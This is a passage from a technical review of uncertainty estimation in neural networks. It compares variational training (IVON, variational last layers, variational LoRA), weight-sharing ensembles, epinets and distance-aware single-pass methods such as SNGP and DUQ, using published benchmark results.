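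Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. With IVON instead of AdamW, perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token) fell from 18.1 to 17.9 for the model with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 for 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 for 773 million, where the NLL fell by about 0.03. Both optimisers trained for the same number of steps, so AdamW had less computing time. Shen and colleagues also took AdamW's settings from earlier work but searched for IVON's on a smaller model. Averaging several samples lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight.

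A smaller test on CIFAR-10 covered more methods. The last column is the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

| Method | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 0.288 | 4.0% | 86.7% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.289 | 5.3% | 87.0% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.284 | 3.3% | 86.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.242 | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| SWAG | 0.230 | 2.4% | 88.9% |
| IVON | 0.219 | 0.8% | 89.2% |
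| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 0.198 | 1.4% | – |
| Five IVON runs combined | 0.179 | 2.9% | – |

IVON had the best NLL of the methods that train one network, but the ensemble was clearly better. On heavily corrupted images, SWAG was noticeably better than IVON.

The variances seem to contain useful information about the weights. Shen and colleagues used them to estimate, from the training data alone, how well a network would do on examples left out of training. On ImageNet, this estimate followed the actual test loss closely, while a similar estimate from AdamW's running averages fell towards zero. However, they had chosen the starting value of h partly to make the estimate accurate.

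The ImageNet and GPT-2 figures come from IVON's developers and still need independent confirmation. Independent evidence on smaller problems comes from a 2021 NeurIPS competition, in which the organisers compared each entry's predictions with those of a near-exact posterior. A mixture of several runs of an earlier IVON version won both tracks.

Prediction still takes the most computation, since 64 samples require 64 passes through the network. Klein avoids the repeated passes on small embedded processors by assuming that the signals inside the network, like the weights, are Gaussian. A single pass can then carry a mean and a variance through every layer. With optimised code, this ran several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling.

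### Variational last layers

Harrison and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by giving only the last layer a distribution. For regression, the first term of the bound then has an exact formula. If φ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute for an input, w̄ and S the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights, and v the noise variance, each example contributes

log N(y; w̄ᵀφ, v) − φᵀSφ / (2v)

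The first part is the usual Gaussian log-likelihood. The second part penalises uncertainty on the training inputs, because φᵀSφ is the variance of the prediction due to uncertain weights. The predictive distribution is a Gaussian with mean w̄ᵀφ and variance φᵀSφ + v. Neither training nor prediction requires random draws.

Classification has no exact formula, so Harrison and colleagues use a looser bound. For an input with true class y, it is

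z̄_y − log Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ + vₖ/2)

where z̄ₖ is the mean of the logit for class k and vₖ its variance. Suppose two logits have means of 2 and 0 and variances of 1, and the first class is correct. The bound then gives a loss of 0.63, while the true average loss is about 0.24. Training therefore penalises variance more than the evidence lower bound would, which favours a Gaussian that is too narrow. The standard version of the classifier also still draws samples at prediction time, but only from the last layer, so they take little computation.

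With 512 features and ten classes, the layer needs ten covariance matrices of about 262,000 entries each. These are easy to store, but a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens would have to treat the weights as independent.

The table shows results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, with the AUROC for detecting house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
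| Ordinary network | 80.4% | 0.941 | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Variational last layer | 80.7% | 0.913 | 4.0% | 84.9% |
| Variational last layer, added after training | 80.7% | 0.831 | 6.3% | 84.3% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 80.4% | 1.048 | 21.0% | 83.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2% | 0.762 | 3.1% | 80.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.674 | 4.1% | 81.2% |

The variational layer was as well calibrated as the ensemble and better at detecting house numbers, but its NLL was much worse. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace had the lower ECE, at 1.0% against 2.2%, so neither method is consistently better. In regression, the ensemble had the lower NLL on all six datasets.

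The layer can also sit on top of a frozen language model. Harrison and colleagues took features from OPT-175B and trained classifiers on them to tell positive from negative film reviews. With small training sets, the variational layers had much lower NLL and ECE than an ordinary small network trained on the same features.

### Variational LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by changing a layer's weights to W₀ + BA, where W₀ stays fixed, A starts with random values and B starts at zero. *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns a Gaussian over A and trains B as usual, because applying Bayes by Backprop to both matrices did not give satisfactory results. If B has noise from the start, the noise passes through A and disturbs the pretrained model before it has learned anything from fine-tuning. With noise only in A, the noise has no effect while B is zero, and its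 effect grows only as B does.

This also halves the additional memory. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, and BLoB adds another 32,768 standard deviations. Two further changes speed up training. BLoB sets each standard deviation to the square of a trained parameter, which lets small values change faster than the formula in Bayes by Backprop does. It also randomly flips the signs of the noise for each example, so the examples in a batch do not all get the same noise.

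Wang and colleagues argue that Laplace-LoRA is limited because it can only widen the distribution around weights that may already have overfitted. Variational training can also move the mean. Later results support this argument. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on common-sense questions, and the NLL averaged 1.74 with AdamW, 0.65 with BLoB and 0.80 with IVON applied to LoRA. Predictions used only the mean weights, without sampling, so the whole improvement came from better mean weights.

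IVON-LoRA is simpler than BLoB, since the user only has to replace the optimiser. The first paper on it, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), reports that it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B by 2.8% over AdamW and improved the ECE by 4.6%. In the 2025 paper, one weight sample per training step was enough and added almost no overhead. IVON-LoRA gives both A and B a distribution. Wang and colleagues' warning against this does not apply if B's initial variance is close to zero, and IVON's settings can make it small.

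AdamW is a weak baseline here because temperature scaling alone removed much of the overconfidence in Yang and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned models. Part of the gain from variational training probably comes from the same correction. At prediction time, both variational methods can use the mean weights in a single pass or average predictions over several weight samples, and neither needs the backward passes that Laplace-LoRA requires.

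### Does independence understate uncertainty?

Bayes by Backprop and IVON treat all weights as independent, which critics say makes the Gaussian too narrow. For example, suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, because the data determine their sum well but not their difference. The independent Gaussian that maximizes the evidence lower bound gives each weight a variance of only 0.19, because a wider one would put probability on sums that the data rule out.

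| Quantity | Exact variance | Independent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weights | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the weights | 3.80 | 0.38 |

Predictions on familiar inputs depend mostly on what the data determine, here the sum, and their estimated uncertainty is somewhat too large. Predictions on unfamiliar inputs may depend on the difference, and then the estimated variance is ten times too small, so the error is worst where a warning would be most useful. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, but saw no harm from this in their mushroom test.

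One reply is that larger networks need a less detailed posterior, because their layers create correlations. In BLoB, for example, the entries of A are independent, but each one affects every weight in a column of BA. If the rank is 1 and B is (1, 2), the two weights in a column are a and 2a, which are perfectly correlated. Similarly, two layers of independent weights can act like one layer with correlated weights. Deep networks can therefore represent such posteriors, but training may not find them.

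Training can also adapt the network to independent noise. Daxberger and colleagues found that ignoring correlations hurt the Laplace approximation considerably, but they added the Gaussian only after training. IVON learns its Gaussian during training, so the means can move to values where independent noise does little damage.

The evidence is mixed. In the CIFAR-10 test, IVON matched SWAG, whose Gaussian includes some correlations between weights, at detecting images of house numbers, but SWAG did better on heavily corrupted images. In a small regression example, IVON's uncertainty rose in the gap between clusters of data, where Wilson and Izmailov had found another variational method overconfident.

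On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, IVON with sampling raised the ECE of the smallest network, with 272,000 weights, from 2.0% with SGD to 6.0%. For three networks with 1 to 11 million weights, it lowered the ECE from 12.6–17.6% to 1.9–4.9%. This difference may not support the claim about size, because the smallest network probably could not memorise the training data, so ordinary training had left little overconfidence to correct.

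Ignoring correlations between weights may also matter less than covering only one mode. In Fort and colleagues' test, adding correlations to a Gaussian around one solution made its samples' predictions differ more, but still far less than those of independent training runs. Combining five IVON runs cut the NLL on CIFAR-10 from 0.219 to 0.179, although every run treated its weights as independent.

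## Ensembles that share one network's weights

Ensembles of SWAG or IVON models need repeated training runs. To avoid this, other researchers put several members into one network, where the members share weights or at least divide up its capacity. These members may then make the same mistakes.

### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all members the same weight matrix W in each layer and let each member rescale it with two short vectors of its own:

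Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The vector rᵢ has one number per input of the layer and sᵢ has one per output, so member i multiplies the weight from input a to output b by the a-th entry of rᵢ and the b-th entry of sᵢ. The matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Training adjusts W and the vectors together.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Five ensemble members that share these weights add 2,000 numbers each, for a total of 1.01 million, while five separate networks would need 5 million for the same layer.

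The software never has to build the members' matrices, because

x Wᵢ = ((x ∘ rᵢ) W) ∘ sᵢ

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), r = (1, −1), s = (1, 0.5) and the input is (1, 2). Multiplying the input by r gives (1, −2), multiplying that by W gives (−5, −6), and multiplying by s gives (−5, −3). Multiplying the input directly by the member's matrix, which has the rows (1, 1) and (−3, −2), also gives (−5, −3).

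Since all members share W, they can run together in one batched pass. To classify 32 images with four members, the software stacks four copies of the images into a batch of 128. In each layer, it multiplies each copy by its member's r, then the whole batch by W, then each copy by its member's s. After the last layer, it averages the four predictions for each image.

This saves memory but not arithmetic, since W still has to multiply 128 rows instead of 32. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, counted 2.22 billion multiplications and additions for a prediction with four members on an 18-layer residual network. A deep ensemble needs the same number, and a single network needs a quarter as many. Predictions are faster than a deep ensemble's only if the GPU would otherwise have idle capacity. Wen and colleagues, whose GPU had spare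 capacity, measured a threefold speedup over a four-member ensemble.

They also reduced training compute by splitting each batch among the members. Each member then sees only a quarter of the images per epoch, so they extended training from 250 to 375 epochs. In the running example, this would take about 150 GPU-hours instead of 500.

On CIFAR-10, the weight-sharing ensemble had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.37%, compared with 3.27% for a single network and 2.32% for a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 8.89%, closer to the single network's 9.28% than to the deep ensemble's 6.82%. Its accuracy gain over the single network was about two thirds to three quarters of the deep ensemble's, but the single network had trained for fewer epochs, which may explain part of the gain.

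Wen and colleagues also measured how often the members disagreed. When trained on all of CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than separate networks but more than dropout masks. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as separate networks. At a tenth of the data, BatchEnsemble was as accurate as the deep ensemble (both 76.8%), against 69.4% for one network. They suggest that weights move less from their starting values when there is little data, so members keep their initial differences.

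### The 2026 comparison with deep ensembles

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had four members each, and Monte Carlo dropout used four passes. The corrupted images are at the highest of five severity levels, and "epistemic" means the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between predictions.

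| Test | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10: ECE | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10: NLL | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-10: epistemic | – | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted: accuracy | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Corrupted: ECE | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
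| Corrupted: NLL | 2.545 | 2.357 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Corrupted: epistemic | – | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| House numbers: AUROC | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.884 | 0.924 |
| House numbers: epistemic | – | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble's ECE was within the error bars of the single network's, on both clean and corrupted images. Its members hardly ever disagreed, so their disagreement was almost useless as a warning. On house numbers, disagreement made up 2% of BatchEnsemble's total entropy, compared with 33% for the deep ensemble.

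Training was not much faster than for a deep ensemble either. When Zamyatin and colleagues trained every member on every image, four members took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble, 18 for dropout and 15 for a single network.

To examine the members more closely, they trained a small network with three hidden layers on MNIST digits. The BatchEnsemble members gave nearly identical predictions on digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The separately trained networks differed clearly in both predictions and weights.

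Zamyatin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little diversity. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a rank-one matrix, which is not true of two arbitrary matrices. BatchEnsemble has far fewer parameters than separate networks, so the combinations of weights it can reach have measure zero among all combinations, like a line in a plane.

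This argument shows that BatchEnsemble is more restricted, but not that its members have to be alike, since points on a line can be far apart. BatchEnsemble can even represent completely separate, narrower networks. If r and s contain only zeros and ones, and each member has its ones in different places, the members use different blocks of W and share no weights. However, the ordinary training loss does not encourage members to differ.

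The disagreement with the earlier results is hard to resolve. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute it mostly to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. The original study also analysed diversity in the members' predictions and found a moderate amount, although Zamyatin and colleagues write that it did not analyse this.

Network size alone is probably not the answer. Laurent and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on a wide residual network with 36 million weights, and its NLL was 0.206, against 0.200 for the single network. (This is only partly independent evidence, because Zamyatin and colleagues took most of their settings from the same software library.)

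The vectors' starting values may also matter. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) lists two ways to initialise them, random signs and random Gaussian values. Wen and colleagues report using random signs. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so most members started as mild variations on W. Two members drawn this way have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.64 before training (1/1.25²), compared with about zero for random signs. None of these studies compared the two initialisation methods under otherwise equal conditions.

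Convolutional layers normally rescale whole channels, but Zamyatin and colleagues also tried the more flexible option of rescaling within each 3 × 3 filter. This lowered the ECE to 0.025 and raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.911, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. It also loses nearly all of the saving in parameters, because each member adds six per filter of nine weights. Four members therefore need 33 parameters per filter, including the nine shared weights, while four separate networks need 36.

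### Packed-Ensembles, MIMO and Masksembles

In a Packed-Ensemble, the members share no weights at all. They divide one network's capacity among themselves. Laurent and colleagues split the channels of every layer into groups, one per member, and each output channel reads only the inputs in its own group. Software libraries already offer this operation as a grouped convolution, so all members run in a single pass. Compared with the original layer, the number of weights changes by a factor of

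α² / (Mγ)

where M is the number of members, α is a factor by which the whole layer is widened first, and γ is a further split inside each member. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, each member is half as wide as the original network. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer becomes four layers of 500 by 500, which again have a million weights in total. With γ = 2, they have half a million.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output), by Havasi and colleagues, shares all weights between ensemble members except those in the first and last layers. During training, the network receives several different images at once and labels each at a separate output. Because one image doesn't help to label another, training encourages separate computations for each. To make a prediction, the user feeds the same image to every input and averages the outputs, which takes one forward pass.

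Masksembles, by Durasov and colleagues, are closer to dropout, except that the user draws a few masks before training and keeps them fixed. Each mask defines one member. The user can adjust the overlap between masks from complete, which gives a single network, to none, which gives separate small networks. If one member uses units 1–6 of ten in every layer and another uses units 5–10, they share two units per layer, but only 4 of the 36 weights that each uses between two such layers. Each member needs its own forward pass.

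Laurent and colleagues compared all of these on CIFAR-10, with four members in each ensemble. The table shows their results for the wide residual network, including the AUROC for detecting house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC | Weights (millions) | Operations per prediction (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.4% | 0.200 | 0.029 | 93.2% | 36.5 | 6.0 |
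| BatchEnsemble | 95.6% | 0.206 | 0.027 | 92.5% | 36.6 | 23.8 |
| MIMO | 94.7% | 0.234 | 0.034 | 90.6% | 36.5 | 6.0 |
| Masksembles | 94.0% | 0.186 | 0.016 | 95.0% | 36.5 | 23.8 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 96.2% | 0.133 | 0.009 | 96.5% | 19.4 | 4.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.8% | 0.143 | 0.013 | 96.0% | 146.0 | 23.8 |

The Packed-Ensemble was slightly better than the deep ensemble on every measure, with 13% of the weights and 17% of the operations. The designs that kept the members' weights completely or partly separate were better calibrated.

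The Packed-Ensemble's lead depends on the network having spare capacity. With the 18-layer network, it was less accurate than the deep ensemble (94.3% against 95.1%) and had a higher NLL (0.178 against 0.156), though the ECEs were almost the same. CIFAR-10 is easy for a network with 36 million weights, and members half as wide can evidently still solve it. On a problem that is hard for the full network, narrowing the members would presumably hurt more.

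These figures also come from Laurent and colleagues, who developed Packed-Ensembles and ran the competing methods themselves. MIMO did better than a single network on the two smaller architectures, so its poor result here may not be typical. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that small separate networks did worse than BatchEnsemble. Four 14-layer networks, which together used slightly more memory than a 32-layer BatchEnsemble, reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.9% for BatchEnsemble. Wen and colleagues made their small networks shallower, while Laurent and colleagues made theirs narrower, which may explain why their results differ.

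### Epinets

An epinet is a small network added to a large one, which can already be trained. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Epistemic Neural Networks* to predict several answers jointly. None of the metrics used so far measures how well a network does this.

Suppose a machine has ten copies of a part and works as long as one of them does. Each part has a 50% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the machine has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing. If all ten parts come from one batch that is either entirely good or entirely bad, it fails half the time. The prediction for any single part is the same in both cases, so only a joint prediction, which gives a probability to every combination of answers, can distinguish the two cases. Osband and colleagues prove that a model can have a good NLL on single inputs and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing,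 but a low joint NLL guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

The joint prediction for n inputs is

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z)

In a deep ensemble, z is the number of the member. In an epinet it is a short list of random Gaussian numbers, and each draw of z gives a slightly different network:

logits(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + prior(x, z)

The base is the large network, and φ(x) stands for features it has already computed, such as its last hidden layer. The prior is a small network with fixed random weights. Each training step draws a few values of z and minimises the ordinary loss. Gradients from the epinet do not flow back into the base network's features.

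The untrained part makes the predictions differ. Suppose it adds 0.8 to a logit for one value of z and subtracts 0.8 for another. On the training data, the learned part can reduce the loss by cancelling both. On an input unlike the training data, the learned part has not been trained to cancel them, so the two logits still differ by 1.6. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure with randomly perturbed targets approaches the exact Bayesian answer as z gets longer, but no such proof exists for deep networks.

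On ImageNet, *Epistemic Neural Networks* froze trained residual networks and trained an epinet for nine epochs, compared with 90 for the networks themselves. In the running example, this would add at most about 10 GPU-hours. The list z had 30 numbers and the learned part had 50 hidden units, adding roughly 1.6 million weights to the 25 million or so in a 50-layer network. The base network runs only once per image, so even 1,000 draws of z accounted for less than half of the total computation.

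This combination achieved better joint NLL than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, although it had fewer weights than two of those networks combined. It also beat MIMO and Monte Carlo dropout, which Osband and colleagues had tuned for joint predictions. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similar advantage over ensembles when the test images differ from the training images.

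For single images, classification error and NLL were about the same with the epinet as without it. The claim that the epinet matches or beats large ensembles therefore applies only to joint predictions, and someone who only wants calibrated probabilities for one input at a time has no reason to add one.

The way Osband and colleagues measured joint NLL also rewards a model for treating all its uncertainty as epistemic, whether or not that uncertainty is highest on the right photographs. They built each test batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from just two ImageNet photographs, because ten random ones would be almost unrelated. Copies of a photograph always have the same label, so a model scores better if it treats their labels as linked. Suppose one photograph appears ten times and a model gives its true label a probability of 0.5. If the model treats the ten labels as independent, its joint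 NLL is 6.93. If it attributes all its uncertainty to z, so that the ten labels are either all right or all wrong, its joint NLL is only 0.69. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the repetition. They repeated the test with random crops and flips and got the same ranking, but the labels in each group were still identical.

The epinet also needs tuning. Its results got worse quickly when the untrained part was too strong. In tests on small synthetic problems, making that part too weak also hurt the joint predictions.

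### Why wider networks may disagree less

Even separately trained networks may disagree less as they get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case where this is easy to prove, an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose the predictions of single networks have a variance of 0.08 across training runs. The averages of groups of eight then have a variance of 0.01, which approaches zero as the groups get larger. The single networks still disagree as much as before, but anyone who compares only the group averages would conclude that there is hardly any epistemic uncertainty.

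Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a wide network, because each layer sums over many units, which averages out their differences. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and varied their width. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on pictures of clothing than on digits by 0.188 at the original width, but by only 0.100 at 128 times that width. The AUROC for detecting the clothing nevertheless rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. A warning threshold chosen on a small model could therefore fail on a larger one, even if the larger one ranks the images at least as well. Detection may not hold up everywhere, since Fellaji and Pennerath found that it clearly deteriorated with width for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

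In another test, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and compared the group averages. With larger groups, the averages disagreed less on house numbers and detected them somewhat less well. But larger groups also meant fewer groups, down to two groups of twelve, and two groups give a poor estimate of disagreement whatever their size.

If a wide network contains many different smaller ones, it should be possible to extract them. Kirsch searched a single wide MNIST network, without changing its weights, for ten sets of masks that each kept the training loss low but differed from one another as much as possible. Each mask selects some rows and columns of a weight matrix, which is BatchEnsemble's formula with r and s restricted to zeros and ones. The ten subnetworks had nearly as much epistemic uncertainty as ten separately trained networks of the full width. This supports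 the idea that BatchEnsemble's members are alike because nothing in training pushes them apart, rather than because the formula prevents diversity. However, the entropy of the subnetworks' averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's prediction.

With large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch skipped the search. These networks normally average their features over all parts of the image before classifying it, so he classified each part separately and treated the resulting predictions as ensemble members. Disagreement among the members often identified wrong predictions better than the original network's entropy did, but the calibration error was higher for the residual networks, and temperature scaling removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and says they are consistent with his hypothesis but do not prove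 it.

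## Single-pass networks that respond to distance from the training data

An ensemble signals uncertainty when its members disagree, but they can also agree confidently about an input unlike anything in the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) showed this on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A deep ensemble was confident everywhere except along the line between the classes, because its members had all learned nearly the same boundary.

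An ordinary classifier computes each logit as a dot product of the input's features and a class's weights. Its confidence therefore depends on the features' distance from the boundary between classes, not on their distance from the training examples. The hidden layers can add a problem called feature collapse. Training favours discarding whatever does not help separate the training classes, so an unfamiliar input may end up with the same features as a familiar one. A network that tells apples from bananas by colour alone could give a red car the features of an apple. Feature collapse also affects last-layer dropout and last-layer Laplace.

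Several methods address these problems within a single network, which makes its prediction in one pass.

### The best prediction far from the data

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, asked what a classifier should predict if the labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything, including the worst case for the classifier. For both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the answer is

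p(y | x) = P(familiar) · p_train(y | x) + P(unfamiliar) · 1/K

where p_train is the prediction learned from the training data and K is the number of classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top class 95%, but the input has only a 20% chance of being familiar. The best probability for that class is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. Estimating P(familiar) requires some measure of distance from the training data, and Liu and colleagues call a network distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with that distance.

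The worst-case assumption is cautious. In the journal version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), Liu, Padhy and colleagues acknowledge that there is good reason for a network trained on trucks not to spread its probability evenly when shown a pickup truck.

### How SNGP works

Their method is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP):

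1. Train the network as usual, but at every step estimate the largest singular value λ̂ of each hidden weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. If λ̂ exceeds a limit c, multiply the matrix by c/λ̂. This is spectral normalisation.
2. Pass the last hidden features h(x) through a layer with fixed random weights W and offsets b: φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)
3. Compute the logit for class k as φ(x)ᵀβₖ, where training adjusts βₖ.
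4. In the last epoch, add up a precision matrix for each class: Σₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ, where pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for training example i.
5. For a new input, compute the variance v = φ(x)ᵀ Σₖ φ(x) and divide the logit by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax.

Step 1 relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the correction never changes by more than α times the change in the input, with α below 1, two different inputs cannot end up with identical features. After L blocks, their distance d has changed to something between

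(1 − α)^L · d and (1 + α)^L · d

With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, the distance stays between 0.28 and 3.1 times its original size. With α = 0.5, the bounds are 0.0002 and 130, which are too wide to guarantee much. The proof also requires as many features as input dimensions, while most classifiers have far fewer. A tight limit c can reduce accuracy, so Liu and colleagues tune c and claim only that the network approximately preserves distances.

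The distance between raw inputs also does not always reflect how much they differ in meaning. Noise can change every pixel of a photograph without changing what it shows, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Steps 2 and 3 approximate a Gaussian process that measures the similarity of two inputs as exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). An exact Gaussian process would need a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which is 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals this similarity when averaged over the random weights, so a linear layer on top of D = 1,024 random features is a good substitute. Step 4 applies the last-layer Laplace approximation to those features.

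The cosine makes the difference from an ordinary last layer. However far h(x) moves, φ(x) keeps a length of about 1, but it becomes nearly perpendicular to the φ of every training example. The logit therefore shrinks towards zero and the variance rises to its maximum. Suppose 90 training examples have identical features and 82 of them belong to the first of two classes. SNGP would then give these predictions:

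| Distance from the training features | Logit | Variance | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Most of the drop comes from the shrinking logit, since even the largest variance divides it by only 1.18. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues also multiply the similarity by a constant chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out data, and they note that it works much like the temperature in temperature scaling.

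### SNGP against deep ensembles

SNGP needs one training run with slightly more work per step. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, a prediction took 6.25 milliseconds, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. With BERT, a 2018 language model, the figures were 17.36, 10.42 and 84.46. In these two tests, SNGP took 60–67% longer than an ordinary network but was five to six times faster than the ensemble.

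The table shows the journal version's results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Each ensemble has ten networks, and the AUROC is for detecting images of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | ECE on corrupted images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80.4% | 0.941 | 10.7% | 25.8% | 79.9% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 80.5% | 0.951 | 11.1% | 26.8% | 79.8% |
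| Gaussian process layer only | 80.3% | 0.767 | 3.4% | 5.9% | 83.5% |
| SNGP | 80.3% | 0.761 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 84.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.2% | 0.762 | 3.1% | 13.6% | 80.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.674 | 4.1% | 14.6% | 81.2% |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 82.5% | 0.635 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 83.8% |

SNGP had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the deep ensemble, especially on corrupted images, and was better at detecting house numbers. The ensemble was more accurate and had the better NLL. The results were similar on ImageNet, where SNGP had the lower ECE (1.3% against 1.7%) and the ensemble had the better NLL (0.857 against 0.93). The comparison does not include an ordinary network with temperature scaling, so part of SNGP's advantage in calibration may come from the constant fitted on held-out data.

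Distance-awareness helped much less when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. SNGP had an AUROC of 79.8% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images it was trained on, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary network and 81.4% for the ensemble.

The table also gives reason to doubt that spectral normalisation adds much, since the Gaussian process layer alone did nearly as well as full SNGP. In the 2020 paper, both parts seemed necessary. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 17.5% with the Gaussian process layer alone, 17.8% with spectral normalisation alone and 9.0% with both. In the journal version, it was 10.0% with the Gaussian process layer alone and 9.9% with both. The later experiments set the scale of the variance differently, which may explain the change.

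The evidence for spectral normalisation is better outside image classification. Liu and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and tested whether they could detect 60 other classes. The AUROC was 64.0% for an ordinary network, 65.4% with the Gaussian process layer alone, 67.2% with SNGP and 67.1% with an ensemble. In a test of whether BERT could detect requests outside a chatbot's services, the AUROC was 94.1% with the layer alone, 96.9% with SNGP and 96.4% with an ensemble.

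Data augmentation is a strong competitor on corrupted images. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, cut an ordinary network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 15.3% to 3.5%, well below SNGP's 9.9%. SNGP did better on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 6.0% compared with AugMix's 13.1%. AugMix also raised accuracy on corrupted images considerably, while SNGP hardly raised it.

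### DUQ and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. Each class c has a centre e_c, a moving average of the features of its training examples, and the network computes

K_c = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

where f(x) is the feature vector, W_c a learned matrix for the class, n the number of coordinates of the centre and σ a length scale. At the paper's σ = 0.1, a typical gap of 0.1 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and a gap of 0.3 gives 0.01. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The scores need not sum to one, so they can all be low, which gives the network a way to answer "none of the above".

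To prevent feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty during training:

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

The penalty applies to scores that change too slowly with the input as well as to scores that change too quickly. If it applied only to fast changes, the network could give every input the same scores. van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, where features could still collapse.

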